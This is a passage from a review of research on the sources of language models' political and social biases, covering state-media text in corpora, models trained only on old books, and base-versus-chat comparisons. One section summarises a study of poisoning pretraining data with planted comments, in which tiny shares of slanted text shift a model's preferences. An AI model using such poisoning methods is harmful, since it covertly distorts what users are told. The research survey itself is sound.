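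Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, so counting only state outlets' own pages would miss most of the matching text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for FineWeb and its multilingual companion, in which state media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The CulturaX figures imply about the same share, since 12% of 1.64% is also 0.2%, though the two studies used different corpora and lists of outlets.

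State outlets supply far more of the text in smaller languages than in English. They account for 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, but their share of English pages never exceeded about 0.6%. Within English state media, the share of pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of this rise comes from applying 2025 labels to every year, and with 2022 labels the share rose from 33% to 82%. The steepest change began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because those broadcasters had started blocking crawlers. Blocking therefore seems to have changed the mix of at least one kind of news in a real corpus.

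Some state-aligned text comes from unofficial outlets. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl contains pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in huge quantities.

Developers of commercial models might have filtered out such text, so Waight and colleagues' second study tested whether the models could reproduce it. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated text and gave commercial models the first half of each. GPT and Claude models reproduced the second half, exactly or almost exactly, for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, even though the state phrases had more possible endings and were harder to guess. The models' training data therefore almost certainly included this text. The study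 doesn't show any effect on opinions, because a model can memorise a slogan without favouring its view in other answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study supplies the causal evidence. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on three sets of 64,000 Chinese documents each, saving a checkpoint after every 6,400 documents. The first set was scripted news. The second was state-controlled news that hadn't followed a script but matched the first in topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX without the state-coordinated documents.

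They then gave every checkpoint the same short post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether the checkpoint's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each model's answer about half the time. After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

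When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model further trained on 64,000 scripted news articles answered no and described China as a democracy, while the one further trained on ordinary web text still described it as autocratic. But when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on ordinary web text answered as positively as the one trained on scripted news.

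All three sets made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, exceeding that of other state-controlled news on similar subjects, but Chinese web text without recognisable state wording also moved the model in the same direction. The effect was weaker when the team asked in English. It spread more to Japanese, whose writing system shares many characters with Chinese, than to Spanish or Russian.

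The team obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of the scripted news shrank when the team post-trained in Chinese instead of English. Since developers of commercial models presumably post-train in Chinese, the main experiment may overstate how much of the effect survives in their products. The "almost 80%" is also a win rate, so it doesn't measure how much friendlier the answers became.

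### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text mainly shapes answers in Chinese, commercial models should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants judge which was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about another subject.

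With language models as judges, the figure for questions about China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference was greater in each company's larger model. Several models were also friendlier to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

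These two studies varied the language of the question and showed that switching to Chinese causes friendlier answers, but attributing that effect to state media is an inference. Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides state scripting. Censors remove criticism, writers censor themselves, and many people sincerely support their government. Post-training could also contribute. A comparison of base and chat models mentioned earlier found a tilt towards China only after post-training.

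Language does not always matter this much. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes conflicting results, including a survey in which chat models gave broadly Western answers whether asked in English, Russian, Chinese or Turkish, and another study in which the effect of language depended on the question. The results may differ because the studies covered different topics. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions, where state wording is most common, and a survey about family life or religion would involve much less of it.

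### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language were more often the friendlier ones. In the freest countries, there was little difference between the languages, or a slight one in the opposite direction.

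This is a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom is also correlated with other factors, such as wealth and the amount of independent writing online. The pattern didn't appear for questions about the United States or China, as it should have if models were simply more polite about everyone in certain languages. This narrows the explanation to something specific to each language and its own country's government, but doesn't show that state media is the source.

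The models in the paper are old because the review took almost a year and a half. In a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues report that they reran the comparison on GPT-5.5 with 38 countries and found the same pattern. They also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Their companion website has further results for current models.

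The evidence that scripted Chinese text affects model outputs is stronger taken together than any single finding. The text is in the pretraining corpora, commercial models have memorised some of it, and adding more of it to training changes a model's answers. Commercial models also answer differently in different languages, as we would expect if scripted text affected their answers. It is not known how much of that difference comes from scripted text and how much from the other ways Chinese writing about China differs from writing in other languages.

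### Slanted text from the start of pretraining

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, avoided the problem of late training by mixing slanted text into the corpus from the beginning. They studied deliberate manipulation through public comments on web pages, and estimated that planted comments could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in a corpus, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

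They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, plus a very small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in sentences that weren't in its training data, where 50% means no preference. The table gives the average results for the largest model.

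| Slanted share of training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Adding one token of this text per 100,000 was enough to give the base model a clear preference, and adding a hundred times as much less than doubled the effect. Post-training on examples unrelated to these companies then removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

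Although the paper's title includes the word "propaganda", the tested claims were about brands, so the results are limited evidence about politics. Few web pages argue about whether Boeing or Airbus has the better after-sales service, so the corpus contains little to counter a small amount of one-sided text. But it already contains a great deal of argument on both sides of abortion and taxes. The models also saw the same small set of short, slanted passages repeatedly, whereas the web's political text comes from a great many authors who agree only loosely.

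### A late dose and a slight tilt

Except in Graf and colleagues' work, these experiments train a model on concentrated one-sided text at the end of its training. The explanation they are meant to support, however, involves a slight bias spread across all of pretraining.

Waight and colleagues' 64,000 documents contained at most 33 million tokens, less than 0.002% of the two trillion that Llama 2 had already trained on. In a hypothetical corpus of one trillion tokens, with 30 billion tokens of left-leaning political text and 20 billion of right-leaning, a developer would have to add 10 billion right-leaning tokens to balance the two, 300 times as many as in the Llama experiment. If text had the same effect at every stage of training, adding 33 million tokens would make almost no difference.

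The added text affects the model's outputs because the model is trained on it last. Later training partly overwrites earlier training, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and in their experiment the added text was also nearly all the Chinese that Llama 2 had recently been trained on. The size of the shifts in these studies is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect from ordinary web text. The slant of web text could have a weaker effect, because the model is also trained on opposing views, or a stronger one, because the slant is present throughout training.

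Text added late in training may also change the model differently from text included throughout pretraining. A base model tends to match the voice of a document's opening, and a few thousand articles from one side at the end of training may mostly change the voice it uses when the opening doesn't indicate one. Post-training also changes this default voice, so these experiments could resemble post-training more than pretraining, even when they use the same next-word prediction task as pretraining.

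Changing a model's political lean with added text also doesn't show where the lean came from. Grokipedia articles could have cancelled Qwen3's tendency to accept left-wing arguments even if that tendency came entirely from post-training.

The objection that these experiments use unusually concentrated text applies less to China. State-coordinated wording appears in as much as a quarter of the Chinese documents on some political subjects, and censorship removes many of the replies, so the ordinary corpus on those subjects already resembles the text added in the experiments. English political text is much less one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about two to one, so a model still trains on plenty of both.

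No published study seems to have varied the mix of left-wing and right-wing text from the start of pretraining and then measured a model's political answers. Cost can't be the whole reason, at least for small models, since Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four servers. Small models are bad at answering questionnaires, but Graf and colleagues avoided questionnaires by comparing the probabilities of two endings to the same sentence. The same method would work with one ending that supports a tax increase and one that opposes it.

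## Models trained only on text from one period

Most of the partisan-text experiments changed only the last part of a model's training. Several teams, interested mainly in history, have instead trained models from scratch on only old books, newspapers and journals. These models are also a strong test of the data hypothesis, because published opinion about married women's work, homosexuality and interracial marriage has changed greatly since the early twentieth century. If the attitudes a model expresses come from its corpus, a model trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931 should express the attitudes of that time.

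Asking a current model to answer like someone from 1913 is a poor substitute for training a model only on text from that period. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of later events. The corpora that Longpre and colleagues cut off at different years span too short a period to serve as a substitute either.

### talkie-1930 and its modern twin

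In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model of this kind that they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works published up to then has expired.

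They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages from FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation as the period model. talkie-lm, the project's release page, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The pair comes close to showing what the same method would produce if other text replaced the web text, which is the comparison needed to attribute a bias to training data.

However, the replacement changes the kinds of text as well as their date, since talkie's corpus has no blogs, forums or online shops. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, even after they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap. The mix of subjects could also affect the attitudes in talkie's outputs. If talkie writes about women differently from its twin,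 the reason could be the age of its texts, or that court reports mention women in different situations than web pages do.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question gives a context, such as a history of Indian education that an Indian nationalist published in 1922. A model is right if it assigns a higher probability to an authentic answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that ask for a passage from a particular social perspective, talkie was right 24.9% of the time and its twin 13.6%. On questions that ask for missing text from a period source, talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%.

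Training on old text therefore makes old answers more probable, as the data hypothesis predicts. But each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score between 13% and 25%, and talkie's score on social perspectives is only at the top of that range. Some wrong answers were also in modern prose, so talkie could have found them less probable because of their style, even if it hadn't learned the period's views.

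### Moral judgements from before 1931

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on attitudes. It compares talkie with GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions. The researchers turned questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". Other sentences concerned married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, same-sex relations and the employment of an openly gay teacher. The researchers sampled 25 completions of each sentence from each model and usually counted the side that the model chose most often as its answer.

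The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage, for example, was that it is "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Talkie can disagree with a current model without agreeing with the public of 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie took the majority's side on five of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 36% of the time. The polls are an imperfect measure of opinion in 1930 because Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, by which time opinion may have changed. On abortion, one of the three mismatches, the poll asked about a specific case, while the sentence was general.

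The figure of 10 out of 12 also overstates how far apart the two models are in general. The researchers chose contested moral questions, and for the four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, they favoured topics on which opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose between two options. GPT-5.5 is also a commercial assistant with extensive post-training, which could explain some of its positions. Yakura and colleagues point out that talkie's web-trained twin would be a closer comparison, but they didn't test it.

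In the study's main experiment, 240 participants each talked to one of the two models. Those who talked to talkie later gave people of a century ago lower ratings for how much they valued kindness and honesty. Some participants noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted it when asked about particular groups. These observations are anecdotal, but they resemble the gap between current chat models' direct answers and their word associations.

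### Models that stop in 1913

Göttlich and colleagues trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing the models could show how attitudes change with the cutoff, since the rest of the training is nearly constant. Göttlich and colleagues say the models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their periods more reliably than models that rely on prompts, but they give no figures for attitudes to women, sexuality or minorities.

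*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Scanned books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of the text, most of it from the nineteenth century. If the model reflects its corpus, what it generates about women should be closer to the views of 1860 than to those of the suffrage campaigns just before the First World War. Luo and colleagues warn that it may produce offensive text, but they tested its knowledge and language ability, not the attitudes in its output.

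*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes much smaller models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and reports that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. The paper gives this as a content warning and not as a measured rate. Modern models can also write antisemitic text, so a useful test would compare how often a Polish model trained on the older text and a modern Polish model do so when given the same neutral openings.

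### Bestsellers by decade

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes more systematically, but it started from finished modern models. The researchers collected 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s and trained seven copies of Llama 3 70B, one on each decade's novels. They did the same with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral. Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and GPT-4 classified the people in the completions. A separate prompt asked about a woman's fiancé. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

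| Novels from | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Woman has a same-sex partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 2% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 0% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 0% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 6% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 10% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 12% |

On this one prompt, women's share of leadership roles rose from 8% to 22% between the 1950s and the 2010s. Many completions didn't specify the CEO's gender. Among those that did, the share of women rose from 12% to 34%. References to same-sex relationships rose from none in the 1980s to 10% in the 2000s.

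With 50 completions per decade, 8% is four women and 22% is eleven, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining decades makes the trend clearer. The copies trained on novels from before 1990 produced 12 female CEOs in 200 completions, and those trained on later novels produced 23 in 150. For same-sex partners, the counts were 1 in 200 and 14 in 150. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. However, the team trained only one copy of Llama 3 per decade, and Nadkarni and colleagues found that training twice on identical text gives slightly different models.

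Other results fit the novels less well. In the 1950s copy, 28% of completions about a mathematician described a Black person and 20% a white one, which is unlikely to reflect bestsellers from that decade. Associations between Islam and the defacing of a monument were at 36% in the 1980s, 26% in the 1990s and 38% in the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues say the rise in the 2000s was probably due to attitudes after the September 11 attacks, but that would not explain the figure for the 1980s.

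Llama 3's original training may account for some of these oddities. The word "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, according to the paper's word-vector analysis, so the 1950s copy must have combined what Llama 3 had already learned about CEOs with how the novels portray men and women in general. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come more from the books than from the model, because all three models ended up with similar biases. On average across the decades, 69% to 73% of the nurses in each model's completions were women. The results varied much more for the top student in a physics class, who was a woman in 47% of Gemini's completions, 34% of Llama's and 15% of Mixtral's.

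### When the text and the survey come from different years

If a model's attitudes come from its training text, a model trained on writing from the 1950s should match surveys from the 1950s best. *When More Data Is Not Enough* describes a test of this with BERT. The researchers continued BERT's pretraining on English text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, then compared the resulting models with surveys of attitudes to gender and with the shares of men and women in different occupations.

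The model that best matched a survey wasn't always trained on text from the same decade. Changes in the models tended to lag behind major historical events, and the trend went back and forth. The amount of text didn't explain the pattern, since models trained on a growing collection that started in the 1950s behaved much like models trained on single decades.

A lag is compatible with the data hypothesis, because the text published in a decade doesn't reflect only what people thought at the time. People in their sixties write books with views they formed decades earlier, publishers reprint old novels, and new novels have historical settings. However, the study's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell whether the mismatches were large or within the noise.

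In the comparison with occupations, by contrast, the match rose and fell across the models in nearly the same way whether the researchers used job figures from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. They take this to mean that language reflects a long-lasting division of jobs between men and women, which changes more slowly than opinions do.

### Text from later years

Keeping later writing out of a corpus of old texts is difficult. A library may catalogue every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, which is how TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. In the Polish corpus, Kocur found 13 scans from collections that hold modern copyrighted editions. None of these scans had been identifiable from their recorded dates.

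Luo and colleagues estimated the leakage by asking each model about 1,744 historical events. By their more lenient standard, talkie's chat version could describe 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the TypewriterLM chat version with more post-training examples, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The low rates for later events are partly due to poor recall. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as it recalls events from before its cutoff, its training data covers roughly 3% of the later events.

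Leaked opinions are harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A modern editor's introduction to a Victorian novel could criticise the novel's treatment of women without mentioning any event after 1913. But such leakage should make a model trained on old text express more modern attitudes, so it can't explain why talkie's answers differ from GPT-5.5's. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between neighbouring decades, where the expected differences are small.

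### Who got into print, and how well it scanned

Web pages and old books differ in who could write them. In 1930 an author usually needed a publisher, and the book could be scanned later only if a library kept it. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving text overrepresents literate people with connections to institutions and contains little everyday speech. Talkie may therefore be more conservative than the average person of 1930, or more liberal on questions where educated people held more liberal views than the public. Either would help explain its weak match with the polls.

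The bestsellers have a similar problem. Men wrote most of them, but the gap narrowed in recent decades, so the rise in female CEOs could reflect a change in who wrote the novels as well as in what novelists generally thought. This weakens the inference that the text's date was what mattered, but not the case that text shapes outputs, because the text changed either way.

Scanning errors also reduce what a model learns. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. In Kocur's corpus, 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct. Random misspellings have no obvious political direction, but by making a model less capable they could make it look less prejudiced than the old text it was trained on, since more capable models show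 stronger associations in several tests.

### Modern teachers for old models

A base model has to learn to hold a conversation, and few suitable examples survive from 1913 or 1930. Levine and colleagues created examples for talkie from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers during further training, and finally trained talkie on artificial conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After the rating stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like a modern web article.

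Claude's influence probably made talkie's attitudes more modern, so the etiquette manuals are a more plausible source of the old-fashioned ones. If talkie learned how a lady should behave from an 1859 manual, its views on women would come partly from post-training. Testing the base model would avoid this problem, but the Yakura paper is inconsistent about which version it used. It describes the deployed model as instruction-tuned in one appendix, but states in another that the historical model has no instruction tuning.

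Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They built every answer in its post-training data from the words of a passage published by 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write the questions and select the examples, so they may have introduced modern assumptions about which topics and answers were suitable.

### From 1930 to present-day leanings

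Talkie, a model with a standard architecture trained on old text, disapproves of interracial marriage, so next-word prediction and the architecture probably do not produce modern liberal attitudes by themselves. Training on recent text is a good explanation for why current models give modern answers to questions that public debate has largely settled, such as whether a married woman may take a job.

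Pretraining data is a weaker explanation of language models' lean on questions still in dispute. Writing from 1930 differs from today's web far more than left-wing web pages differ from right-wing ones. A model could learn from recent text that it is acceptable for married women to work and still have no clear preference on tax rates or immigration, on which the same text contains plenty of argument for both sides. None of these studies tested whether recent text alone would make a model favour one current party's position over the other's.

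Recent text appears to be enough to produce gender stereotypes. After training on novels from the 2010s, Llama 3 still produced almost twice as many male CEOs as female ones. Most pages in C4 are also fairly recent, so a developer who removed every old book from a corpus would probably still get a model that associates men with leadership.

Talkie's modern twin could help settle the political question. Researchers could give the base versions of both models the 12 moral sentences, along with statements from a current voting-advice tool. If the twin's answers matched GPT-5.5's on most of them, web text would be enough to produce those positions without post-training. If they matched on married women's work but showed no consistent preference on taxes, GPT-5.5's lean on taxes would have to come from something other than web text. Both models are public, but nobody seems to have published this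 comparison.

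## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

The main alternative to the pretraining-data explanation is that post-training adds the biases users see or makes them much larger. Researchers can test this by putting the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it. A bias found only in the assistant more likely comes from post-training, while the same bias in both models probably began in pretraining. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results, partly because base models are very poor at answering questions.

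### Seven pairs of models and 28 pairs of countries

The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from Bladon and Bent, who tested seven pairs of base and chat models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. All had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 79 disputes between two unnamed countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that strayed into its airspace, killing the crew. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and gave each country both roles.

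Each model had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours a country should switch its answer between the two questions, and the main results use only the 31 disputes where models usually did. The score for China is

*log-odds* = ln [ *p*(China) / *p*(other country) ]

averaged over both orders of the two names. Zero means no preference.

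Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the largest change. Its base model scored −0.15, which means it chose China about 46% of the time (odds of 0.86 to 1). That is close enough to an even split to be due to chance. The chat model scored +2.91, which means it chose China 95% of the time (odds of about 18 to 1). Post-training raised the score by 3.06, which multiplied the odds of choosing China by about 21.

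| Chinese model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi moved against it. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction that matches their developer's home region. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, at least six would match, or at least six would not, about 12% of the time. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total shift.

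The preference doesn't seem to depend on facts about real countries. Given invented country names, Qwen's chat model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral's rated "Bretherland" highest. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible reduced its preference for China by about half.

The 18 to 1 ratio still exaggerates what a user would notice, because Qwen was forced to answer with a single letter. When the researchers let Qwen explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China in only about half of 60 answers, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1.

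One result in the study supports the data explanation. All seven base models were more favorable to China when prompted in Chinese rather than English, by an average of 0.32. The shift is small, and the measurements for some of the base models are unreliable, but it appeared before post-training, as Waight and colleagues' account of Chinese state media would predict. The chat models shifted slightly more on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

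The disputes also did not include Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang or Hong Kong, the topics on which Chinese writing is probably most one-sided, so a base model could be neutral about a stray aircraft and still strongly favor one side on Taiwan.

A "base model" is also not always trained only on ordinary text. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on example answers. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Comparing the base and chat versions of such a model can't cleanly separate the web's influence from that of post-training, because the base model already has some of the effects of earlier post-training.

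### Earlier evidence from quizzes and opinion polls

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) had already raised the possibility that post-training causes the left lean. Rozado gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models and five base models, ten times each. The chat models scored left of centre on most quizzes. On the Political Compass Test, where the lowest possible score is −10, they averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored close to the centre.

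The base models also scored about the same as randomly chosen answers would. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid, and software and a human rater agreed on what the models had answered only 56% of the time. Rozado therefore called the base-model results inconclusive. People who cite the paper as proof that post-training causes the political lean sometimes omit this caution.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with Americans who had answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research surveys. For each question, the researchers calculated how far they would have to move a model's answers along the scale of options to reproduce a group's answers. With *N* options,

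*match* = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model always chooses "a great deal" while a group splits evenly between that and the next option. Half the model's answers would have to move one step to match the group's, so the distance is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

The table compares an early OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

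| Survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the tuned model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model matched every group, including liberals, less well than the base model did. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree among themselves.

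The base model's closeness to moderates may be weak evidence of its politics. A model that couldn't interpret the question and spread its answers almost evenly across the options would also tend to look moderate. Post-training also didn't produce the shift in every model. A tuned model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs stayed closest to moderates and people on low incomes, like the base models.

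### Why base models are hard to survey

A base model continues documents. It may follow "Do you support raising the retirement age?" with another survey question, because survey questions often follow one another in its training text. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that when they simply asked base models a political question, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes another team's attempt to survey base models, which failed because the answers changed too much with the wording.

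Forced-choice tests can again compare answers that the model would almost never give. In Bladon and Bent's study, Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%.

The other base models in that study put nearly all their probability on the two letters. This shows that they followed the multiple-choice format, but factors unrelated to the countries could still have determined which letter got more probability.

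Careful tests can make this kind of confusion look like neutrality. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If researchers put "agree" first half the time and "disagree" first the other half, the model will agree with half the left-wing statements and half the right-wing ones, and score in the exact centre. For this reason, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns against reading scores near the centre as moderation, particularly for a small version of Gemma.

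A base model can look neutral and still have learned a political lean from its training text. It might side with the left in most of the editorials it continues, yet answer a political quiz at random because editorials rarely contain multiple-choice questions. Post-training could teach it to answer questions using examples with no political content, and the lean would then show up on the quiz. Rozado raised this possibility in 2024.

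But this argument alone is not enough to defend the data explanation, because it would fit a neutral score from any base model. The data explanation also needs evidence of a lean from a test that works on base models.

### A survey that both versions can answer

Haller and colleagues designed one such test using a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the answers of 192 politicians elected to the national parliament. Each prompt listed one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions, and the model had to predict that politician's answer to one more. After so many examples, even a base model usually continues with "yes" or "no". The bias score is the average probability the model gave to "yes" minus the percentage of politicians who said yes.

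The researchers used seven target statements about values. For Llama 3.1 70B, post-training changed the score by less than 9 percentage points on four of them, including those on free markets and redistribution. The main exception was the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.7 | −28.9 |
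| Llama 3.1 70B | +21.0 | −26.5 |

The base models overestimated support for stay-at-home parenting, and the tuned models underestimated it. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, but the base models gave "yes" an average probability of about 48% and 51%, and the tuned models about 1% and 3%. Because the base models' averages were close to 50%, these models may have favored no view of the family and simply failed to predict that most of these politicians would say no. The change after tuning is therefore not necessarily a switch from traditional to progressive views.

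The tuned models were nearly certain that politicians would disagree, even though a minority agreed, which is harder to explain as confusion. Yet the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, also post-trained, overestimated agreement by only 2.2 points and predicted 90% of the individual answers correctly. The reversal could therefore be partly due to smaller models being unable to infer a politician's view of parenting from 60 other answers and falling back on a default, which post-training seems to have changed.

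The method didn't work for OLMo's base model, which answered "no" to everything. Llama's scores showed no consistent liberal or conservative lean before or after post-training, so the study offers little support for either explanation of the left lean that other tests find.

### Evidence that biases begin in pretraining

Base models lean left more when they write freely than when they answer quizzes. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. The base models' language was slightly closer to that of Democrats in Congress than to that of Republicans, their recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and their tone was somewhat warmer towards left-of-centre figures. On quizzes, the same models again scored near the centre. The chat models' writing leaned left much more strongly.

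Pretraining plausibly gives models a mild left lean, which post-training enlarges. That would also fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant. But the methods have weaknesses. Phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". The methods also relied on another language model to judge the recommendations and the tone. The base models' incoherent writing could also have hidden part of their lean, in which case post-training enlarged it less than it appears.

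*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* avoids questions and free writing altogether. It measures how well models predict what politicians have already said, using

*perplexity* = 2^( −(1/*L*) × log₂ *P* )

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole text and *L* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. A base model can do this as naturally as a chat model, since predicting text is what it trained to do.

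The study covers five pairs of base and tuned models. On speeches from the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 25.2 for the Social Democrats and 30.8 for members without a group, many of them from the far right. After post-training, these figures rose to 30.0 and 36.9. The order of the groups hardly changed, and the correlation between base and tuned models across the eight groups was 0.97 or higher.

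In party manifestos in ten languages, the models consistently predicted text from nationalist parties least well and usually predicted text from social democrats best. Conservatives generally came second, ahead of liberals and of parties further to the left, so the pattern isn't a simple left lean. Large mainstream parties may be easier to predict because the training text contains more writing by and about them, or because they use more conventional language.

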